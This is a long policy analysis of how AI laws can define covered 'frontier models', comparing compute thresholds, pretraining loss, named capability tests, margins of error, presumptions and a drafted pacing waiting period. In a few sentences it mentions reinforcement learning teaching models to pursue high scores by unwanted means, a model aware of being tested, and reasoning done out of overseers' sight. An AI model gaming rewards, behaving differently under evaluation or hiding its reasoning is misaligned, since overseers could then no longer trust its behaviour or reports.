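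SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that "most" is consistent with the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more. A single frontier model is enough to make its maker a frontier developer. But as the National Law Review explains, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified *frontier* model. If Nesov is right, Anthropic would owe California a report on Fable but not on a smaller model that had been the best in the world when it came out.

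Kaplan attributes this to better methods, which he says have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic's rare disclosure of its loss curve reveals three very strong internal models"), a Chinese report on the article, adds his prediction that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. The developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments, but those operations are not part of any model's total.

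The same threshold also covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to cross it, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. More computation also does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

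Kaplan's disclosure and Epoch's projections are compatible, since a threshold can miss some of the strongest models while covering a growing number of mediocre ones. But the disclosure gives a reason to doubt the exact figures in the projections. Outsiders have to estimate the size of most companies' training runs, and Anthropic says they have usually overestimated its own. Nesov had guessed the models in the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations, partly because he assumed Anthropic's chips did arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. He now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers and about half as many chips as he had assumed. Nvidia's newest chips do 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so somebody who knows only how many chips ran, and for how long, can be wrong by that factor. An inspector with access to the company's records would not have this problem.

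Legislators could lower the number as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that techniques discovered in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If that is right, and Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could now build an equally capable model with 10^26. California's Department of Technology has to review SB 53's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes, so methods may improve for a year before the legislature acts.

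None of this makes the threshold vague. A developer whose mediocre model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train knows that the law covers it and can only complain that the law is unwise or unfair. American courts rarely strike down economic regulations on those grounds. Justice Holmes wrote in a 1928 dissent that when a line is needed and logic can't settle exactly where it goes, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark", and later courts have mostly taken that approach to business regulation.

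### Pretraining loss as the number

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different number in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare how well their models predict text and use the results in shared safety standards. Pretraining loss measures the error in those predictions. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p, and the loss is the average over n tokens:

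L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, and a lower value is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens.

Unlike a count of operations, loss measures what the model can do, so a company cannot stay under the limit by finding better training methods. It summarises a very broad range of ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as benchmarks do. Developers can forecast loss and can measure it before reinforcement learning, when the model still lacks many of its most useful or dangerous skills, so they would learn early whether they were going to cross the limit. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own record in response, but he sees three drawbacks in using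 it as a limit.

First, loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A law that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan concludes that regulators can use a model's loss to estimate the least the model can do, but not the most.

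The second drawback is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, by changing how training winds down at the end or by training the model partly on something other than predicting the next token. According to the 机器之心 report, Kaplan reasons that customers do not pay for low loss, so a company loses nothing by raising it, but it could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying.

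*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how perplexity can fail to track capability. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. Auditors would notice that trick. Larsen, Lifland and Westover are less sure about a company that adopts a new training objective or an odd way of dividing text into tokens, since it may be unclear whether this counts as gaming. A law against manipulating the measure would then need its own definition of manipulation, and a developer with an honest reason for changing its methods could not be sure the change was legal.

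Kaplan's third objection is that a legal cap on pretraining could make models less safe. Companies would build smaller base models and rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue high scores by unwanted means. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Scores ranged from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest, down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that somebody might be testing it. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it.

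Loss is also hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledges. OpenAI's latest released model had a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's had 0.237, but the two companies measured loss on different text and in different units. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the way a model divides text into tokens also affects the result. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average error of 0.8, its total error is 200. A second model with the same total error that splits the passage into 200 tokens has an average error of 1.0, so it looks worse although it predicts the passage equally well.

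A law could fix that by dividing the total error by the number of characters. It would also have to specify the text, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily assemble a shared set of texts. The set would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it, but the regulator could still publish the limit.

Drafters could therefore make a limit on loss clear, with some effort, but it would still rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including a capability index and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic spent much of 2026 trying to measure that speedup in its own laboratories, so the estimate would be a poor choice for a company that wants certainty.

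### When precision is worth its cost

Lawyers have long argued about whether to write precise rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or open standards, such as a duty not to drive at an excessive speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing, since officials decide what a rule requires before people act and a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to investigate the problem in advance. A standard takes more work to use because everybody it might cover has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide it.

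Precision is therefore worth more when the same question comes up often. Suppose a numerical AI threshold cost $20 million to research and $100,000 each time a company or regulator applied it, while a capability standard cost $2 million to write and $1 million per application. The total costs would be equal at 20 applications, and the threshold would be cheaper beyond that. When three companies trained frontier models, the case for a standard was fairly strong. If Epoch is even roughly right about 200 models, a numerical threshold looks better. But a threshold that goes out of date has to save enough to cover its extra research cost before legislators revise it. If they had to research a new one every year, 20 applications a year would only break even.

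Kaplow also argued that rules need not be simple. Simple rules can cover harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, and people often mistakenly blame rules in general for this. A speed limit could vary with the weather, the traffic and the type of vehicle and still be a rule, because drivers could look it up. The errors that Kaplan and Epoch point to come from laws that use a single number, so they do not prove that legislators have to leave the question open until a company is in court.

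Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty about a legal standard can make companies either too cautious or not cautious enough. Critics of vague capability definitions usually assume that it makes them too cautious, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Grayned*. Under an uncertain standard, a little extra caution reduces the chance of a penalty, which encourages companies to overcomply. But a company that violates it may escape punishment, which encourages companies to undercomply. The first effect tends to be stronger when the uncertainty is small, and the second when it is large.

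A developer deciding how capable a model to release might face either situation. Suppose it could release a model scoring up to 70 on some index, each point is worth $1 million in sales, and a score above the legal line brings a $20 million fine. If the line is known to be 60, the developer releases a model that scores 60. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 58 and 62, each extra point in that range adds $5 million to the expected fine, so the developer is overcautious and stops at 58. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80, each extra point in that range adds only $500,000 to the expected fine and still brings in $1 million. The developer then releases its best model, which scores 70, and accepts a three in four chance of a fine.

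This gives the public, as well as companies, a reason to want clearer definitions. A phrase such as "high levels of performance" may be open to such different readings that a bold developer ignores it while a more timid one with a weaker model hires lawyers. Rules for counting compute leave much less room for interpretation. In the worked count above, the two readings differ by about a quarter, so a few developers close to 10^26 operations will probably train slightly smaller models than they need to, or comply when they don't have to. That is a modest problem. A bigger concern is that a developer whose strong model took 3 × 10^25 operations can be certain it has no duties under the compute threshold.

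### The argument over 10^25

机器之心 reports that Anthropic had been asking legislators since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers from 10^26 operations to 10^25. In October, a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress leaked to the press.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected the next day. He said in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He renewed the complaint on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Sacks argued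 that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, giving them a competitive advantage.

Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure suggested that the hundredfold gap was too large for at least one leading company. A Claude model that advanced the frontier with 8 × 10^25 operations would use only eight times the proposed threshold of 10^25, and would fall below the existing threshold. But Sacks is probably right that many more companies will cross 10^25 as computing gets cheaper.

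The number of start-ups a lower threshold would affect also depends on how the law counts operations. Suppose a firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and adapts it for accountants. If the law attributes the original training to the firm, the firm exceeds the threshold before it does any training itself. Under a rule like Europe's, it would become a provider only after adding nearly 7 × 10^24 operations of its own. Sacks's objection is much stronger against the first kind of law. A revenue test, like the one California uses for its strictest duties, would also spare most start-ups.

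Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised the same draft for the opposite reason, arguing that it is weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The burden also depends on the duties that the threshold triggers. A low threshold costs a small company little if it only has to publish a short document, but could be ruinous if the company has to pay for outside testing of every release.

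The Center for Data Innovation would rather drop the training-compute threshold. It argues that the threshold can subject developers of equally capable models to different rules, and that training compute is a particularly poor guide to the capability of reasoning models, which do much of their computing when they answer a question. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre, work with industry on a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. It cites the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which changes as the most advanced models improve, as an example.

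The same feature leaves a European developer unsure what to compare its model with. The government's testers could avoid the problem by publishing exact tests and passing scores. Until they did, a start-up could plan more easily around 10^25, even if Sacks is right that the number is far too low.

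## Drafting techniques that reduce the uncertainty, and their costs

A legislature that wants to regulate capability has options other than a word like "high" or a count of arithmetic operations. It can specify which test counts, decide who loses when the result is unclear, and set when duties and penalties begin. California and New York both tried definitions that referred to capability, then removed the reference.

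### How two states dropped capability

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on commonly used benchmarks compared with a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

The clause improved on the European definition by naming a year, so a rival's release in 2026 could not change the standard. But the leading models of the time had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, and Grok 3 did not cross 10^26 until February 2025. So a developer had to compare its model with one that nobody had released, much as Kentucky's sellers had to price their goods in an imaginary market. The legislature could have avoided this by naming a real model and its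 scores.

The final version dropped the comparison and covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The cost floor narrowed the definition to exclude cheap models, after the May clause had widened it to include efficient ones.

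The cost floor was carefully written. The developer had to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, and a reasonable assessment by the developer counted. From 2027, a state agency would have set the number of operations, and the old number would have stayed in force if the agency missed the date. But only the legislature could change the dollar figures. If a run of 10^26 operations cost $120 million in 2024 and prices then halved, an equally powerful model would have cost $60 million and would not have been covered.

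Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The clause that legislators had removed would have partly addressed that objection.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar pair of conditions, 10^26 operations and $100 million. The Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities", so applying the clause required a comparison of capabilities. A small firm that trained on a rival's outputs might not know whether the rival's model had crossed 10^26 operations, let alone whether its own model's capabilities were "similar". The March 2026 amendments adopted California's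 wording and removed the distillation clause, which gave developers certainty but left distilled models outside the law.

### A named test and its margin of error

The most direct solution is to replace the vague adjective with a measurement. A statute could cover any model that breaks into at least half of the networks in a named test. It would also have to specify everything that affects the score, including the version of the test, the software around the model, the number of attempts and whether a human may give hints. A threshold set at a 20-hour time horizon would need the same detail. The developer's problem would then be the difficulty of proving a defined fact, which American courts tolerate under *Williams*.

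The drawback of a fixed test set-up is that the law stops tracking how dangerous a model is. If somebody publishes better attack software, the model becomes more dangerous, but its official score stays the same because the test still uses the old software.

Updating the test set-up is slow in the United States. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a federal regulation can incorporate an outside technical standard only by specifying the version, so the regulation does not change when the standard does. Congress has more freedom, and its definition of "drug" refers to current and future editions of the United States Pharmacopoeia, a private reference work. An AI statute could similarly adopt each new version of a test, but a private body, perhaps with developers on its committees, would decide whom the law covers. Developers would also need some months between a new version's publication and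 its legal effect.

Even a fully specified test gives noisy results, so a good statute has to say what happens near the line. Suppose the line is half of a sealed pool of several thousand practice networks, and testers draw 40 at random. The margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of networks the model broke into and n is the number tested. A model that breaks into 18 of the 40 scores 45 percent, but the margin is about 15 points, so its rate across the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent.

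If the law covers the model unless the developer shows that its rate is below half, the developer needs a result of 14 or fewer out of 40. If the regulator has to show that the rate is above half, it needs 26 or more. With a result from 15 to 25, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. Testing 400 networks would narrow this doubtful range to between 181 and 219, or about 45 to 55 percent. At $1,000 per attempt, the extra 360 attempts would cost $360,000, a minor expense for a leading developer but a serious one for a start-up.

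Who should bear the doubt depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the duty is to publish a safety report, it makes sense for the developer to bear it, since a needless report does little harm. The case for having the regulator bear it is stronger when the duty stops a release. A stated margin also works only when there is a number to apply it to. It would not have helped METR and Anthropic decide how to interpret the evidence about the company's pace.

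### Filters, presumptions and lists

A numerical filter can spare most companies from having to take a hacking test just to learn that a law doesn't apply to them. Under a two-stage definition, only models trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations would have to take the test, and only those above the passing score would owe any duties. The company with 8 × 10^24 operations would have to test its model, but it would then know whether the duties applied.

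The filter's threshold is hard to set. A threshold of 10^26 would have exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 models, while lowering it to 10^24 might require 300 companies to test their models. If each spent $400,000 on testing, it would cost $120 million in total to identify perhaps ten covered models.

A rebuttable presumption is less burdensome because only developers that want to avoid the duty have to gather evidence. The AI Act's presumption at 10^25 operations already works this way. But developers of the strongest models may be unable to prove that their models lack the capability, as METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5 suggest. A drafter can reduce this problem by specifying what evidence is enough, such as a score under 30 percent on the named test. The drafter can also exempt all models below 10^24 operations, whatever they can do. The AI Act has no such exemption.

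European human rights law allows presumptions even in criminal cases if they stay within reasonable limits. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the Strasbourg court accepted one against a traveller who had collected a trunk of cannabis at a Paris airport. Prosecutors in the United States normally have to prove every element of a crime, so presumptions suit civil duties better there.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes another approach, taken from chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance not on it is "new", and a manufacturer has to go through the agency's review before making it. An AI regulator could treat every model above the filter as covered until officials had studied it and added it to a list of familiar models. A developer would only have to check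 the list to know whether such a model was covered. But the rule would also burden developers of many harmless models, and the regulator would have to decide when a new version of a listed model becomes a different one.

### Changing when the law bites

A legislature can also leave the definition loose but protect developers from the consequences. The most complete protection is to have a regulator designate each model and apply the duties only from then on, but this is slow. If the regulator needs four months to test a model and hear the developer, and rivals overtake the model after five, the duties apply for only one of its five months at the frontier.

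Designation also leaves officials free to choose among similar models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but through "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) supports the power but doubts that anybody can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland is probably right, but a process with published reasons would still help, because a developer could compare its treatment with a rival's.

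Trade secrets limit how much detail those reasons can include. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic's pace, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Other developers would learn very little about where the threshold lies from an official decision with similar gaps.

A knowledge requirement protects a developer that missed a fact about its model, as *McFadden* shows, but it also rewards a developer that avoids looking for such facts. The obvious remedy is to add a duty to test every model above a numerical threshold, with a separate penalty for failing to do so.

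A grace period gives a developer time to comply when its model crosses a capability threshold because of something an outsider did. For example, the statute could allow 90 days to file a report after someone publicly demonstrates a new ability. A 90-day period would make little sense for a duty to protect the model's weights, because a thief could steal them overnight. A sensible statute would therefore set different periods for different duties.

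Lighter penalties for a first mistake reduce the fine a developer risks under an uncertain rule, without making the rule any clearer. New York's amended Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A cap that low can defeat the law's purpose. In the earlier example of a developer choosing how capable a model to release, a $20 million fine kept the developer from going above a known threshold of 60. With a $1 million fine, it would release its best model, at 70, and pay the fine. A legislature could avoid this by reserving the low fine for a developer that tested its model properly, reported the error and stopped the violation within 30 days.

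### Who may fill in the definition

In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court gave weight to a business's ability to ask the regulator what a rule means, and some American agencies answer such questions formally. The Internal Revenue Service issues private rulings to taxpayers, and the Commerce Department classifies goods for exporters. An AI agency could do the same if Congress gave it staff who could test models. Its answer would need to bind the government, at least for the version it tested. The agency would also need a deadline, because a developer with a finished model loses money every week it waits. But if silence for 30 days meant that the model was not covered, an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default.

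An agency can also define the statute's terms for everyone. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and an agency's reading counts only as far as it persuades them. Justice Kagan, dissenting, warned that courts would end up deciding what rules will "constrain the development of A.I."

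*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the change with electric motors. Congress told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department decided these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers said motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would choose whichever reading it thought better. If Congress regulated models with "high" capabilities and said nothing more, a developer could rely on an agency's definition for two years and then see a court replace it.

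Congress can prevent much of this by expressly giving an agency the power to define the term. The federal pesticide statute, for example, lets the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declare an organism a "pest". The breadth of the power matters, because an agency authorised only to change the number of operations in a compute threshold could not switch to a capability score when training methods improved.

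A statute that gives an agency very wide power could be challenged under the non-delegation doctrine, the rule against handing over legislative power, although the doctrine's "intelligible principle" test is currently lenient. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, and it kept the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) when it upheld the scheme that funds telephone and internet subsidies. But the Court expects more guidance from Congress when an agency's power could affect the whole economy. A statute that leaves an agency to define "frontier model" would therefore be safer if it also named the dangers that matter and the kinds of evidence the agency must consider. A related rule, the major questions doctrine, requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance.

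*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so it would not govern a California agency's reading of a California statute. EU treaties let legislators give the Commission power to amend only the "non-essential" parts of a law. The Commission can therefore change the 10^25 threshold, but it could not change the law's subject from dangerous capabilities to something else.

### A waiting period in four drafts

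Many people in Washington and San Francisco now want to "pace" AI development, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows how this would work and that somebody will eventually have to write bill text. Amodei (2026) offers principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period is meant to stop AI models from improving their successors faster than people can follow.

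Turned into a clause with as few changes as possible, the proposal might read:

> For 60 days after training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer shall not use it to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models.

The clause is clear about the length of the wait but about little else. It requires the model to be "significantly" more capable without specifying whether the comparison is with the developer's last model, its best model or the best model anywhere. An American court would probably not strike down the whole clause, because some leaps in capability are obvious and the clause regulates business. A developer with a modest improvement could still win its own case by relying on *Connally*, where several wages fit the term "current rate" equally well. European judges applying *Cantoni* would probably also uphold the clause, but then hesitate to approve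 a fine in a doubtful case.

Anthropic's voluntary version has the same weakness. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's promise to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If Anthropic believed that a rival had a stronger model in its laboratory, it could conclude that its own model did not advance the frontier.

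The next draft supplies a measure and a comparison:

> The wait applies to a model that scores at least 8 points higher than the developer's previous model on version 2 of the named index, run with the regulator's published software.

This would satisfy both legal systems fairly easily, because the developer can look up one score and measure the other. But it is seriously flawed as policy, because a developer could keep improving its models indefinitely by less than 8 points at a time and never have to wait. This is a version of the puzzle of the heap. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Research from Anthropic"), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives scores on Anthropic's capability index for three successive models: 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 133 for 3.6 and 140 for 3.7. Neither of the later models would have had to wait, although together they gained 10 points.

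A fixed baseline closes the hole:

> The comparison is with the last model for which the developer completed a waiting period or, if there is none, the strongest model it was using when this Act took effect.

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the baseline, 3.6 could be used at once, but 3.7 would have to wait because it scored 10 points more. After the wait, its score of 140 would become the new baseline. The clause is as clear as before, and all the facts are in the developer's own records. But it is harsh on weaker developers, since a company far behind the leaders could make a large jump and have to wait even though it was still behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. To limit the duty in the same way, the statute would need a filter, such as a minimum score.

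Two uncertainties remain, about when the 60 days begin and which work is off limits. "After training" is a poor starting point because developers keep training a model for months and use early versions internally. Amodei also acknowledges that AI companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, and that the line has to fall somewhere between those and a model that builds its successor alone. The last draft deals with both:

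> A developer must not use a new model for the work listed in the schedule until it has filed the model's score. If the score, allowing for the stated margin of error, could be 8 points or more above the baseline, the developer must wait 60 days from filing.

The schedule would list activities such as writing training code, generating training data and designing experiments for a model above the filter. The filing rule removes the worst notice problem, because a developer that has not yet tested its model knows that it may not use the model for this work. With a margin of error of 2 points, a measured gain of 7 would trigger the wait. Resolving doubt against the developer is defensible here because a developer wrongly made to wait loses 60 days of internal use but can sell the model in the meantime.

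A challenge to this draft would have little chance in either legal system, except on two points. The first is the term "new model", which needs its own definition, such as a model that has had more than 10^24 operations of training since its last filed score. The second is safety research, which Parekh says Anthropic exempts from its 14-day wait. Such an exemption is hard to define because some research, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes the model both safer and more useful. The statute could allow safety research during the wait but bar the use of its results in any training run until the wait ends, though this would delay some safety improvements.

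Amodei would also let an agency lengthen the wait "substantially". Without a cap, a developer that had planned for 60 days could face 300. Capping the wait at 180 days, and requiring a month's notice and published reasons for any extension, would let developers plan.

Enforcement would depend on records of what each model did inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, and an inspector could use similar records to check that a new model had not done any of the listed work.

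Precise terms take longer to draft and can also make a duty less effective. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, on the generous assumption that every incremental improvement has to wait. With an 8-point threshold, fewer models would wait, so the delay would be shorter. The clearest number in Anthropic's promise is its 14-day period, which Häggström considers absurdly short. He calculates that six generations of models would add up to only 84 days.

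### The federal bills

Compute remains the starting point in Congress. According to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations. Larger developers faced more requirements, and the largest would have had to hire licensed auditors. The bill let the Commerce Department adjust the thresholds by rule as technology changed.

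A developer could have applied that definition before training, and the express power to adjust it would have put the department in a strong position under *Loper Bright*. Its weakness, as Kaplan's figures show, is that a frontier model may need fewer than 10^26 operations. Lowering the number by rule would have helped. Replacing it with a capability test might have exceeded a power to adjust "thresholds", so it would have been safer to mention other measures expressly. Trahan has since revised the bill.

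Two other proposals attach heavier consequences to coverage. Transformer reported in December that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. A company under such a rule needs to know for certain in advance whether its model is covered, which favours a numerical filter and a published passing score over comparison with rivals. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Anthropic's trouble in measuring its own pace suggests that this kind of threshold is the hardest to apply, and that such a limit would have to name an index and fix the dates for comparison. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which would give officials time to write definitions, though the models they had in mind might be obsolete by then.

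### Gaming and ageing

Critics of precise tests reply that companies will learn to get around them and that technical progress will make them obsolete. American export controls on supercomputers support the second point. In the 1990s, the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became useless, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

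An AI test could become outdated faster than officials can replace it. Van Arsdale and Frazier give estimates of six months to more than four years for making a federal rule, with an average of a year and a half at the Transportation Department. If a test stays useful for 12 months and its replacement takes 18, the law relies on an outdated test a third of the time. Congress can shorten the procedure, and agencies can sometimes skip it for good cause. For decades, the Agriculture Department used this exception to issue weekly limits on crop sales because it could not predict markets and weather a month ahead. An AI regulator could ask for similar treatment for test updates, while keeping the full procedure for changes to the passing score.

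Gaming a capability index is harder to prevent under a waiting period than under a rule about products. No customer would notice a weak score from a model used only internally, so Kaplan's point that a company can lower its score only by selling a worse product or lying does not apply. A developer could put little effort into testing such a model, or train it to be excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else on the index. To prevent this, the regulator or an independent evaluator inside the company would have to run the test, and the index would have to include research tasks.

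A named test therefore withstands the criticism only if the questions stay sealed, someone other than the developer runs the test, and the statute sets a date for replacing it. Under those conditions, publishing the passing score does no harm. A stated margin of error also withstands the criticism, though it cannot correct for a developer that underperforms on purpose. Numerical filters are hard to falsify but also need regular revision. Presumptions are less vulnerable because the developer has to produce the evidence and officials can reject a suspicious result.

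Grace periods, knowledge requirements and lighter penalties do not depend on any particular test, so they remain useful as tests change. But a developer that manipulates a test result can use all three to delay or reduce its punishment, so the statute would have to deny them to anyone who does this. Official answers to enquiries remain valid only while the model and the methods used to elicit its capabilities stay the same.

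Prospective designation is the best protection against a gamed test. A statute could impose automatic duties and fines only on models that exceed a precise score, and use a broader phrase such as "equivalent capabilities" only to let officials designate a model that scored below the threshold. The vague phrase would then never support a penalty for past conduct. Developers could still complain about selective treatment, and a company that kept a gamed model secret would avoid the duties until someone noticed.
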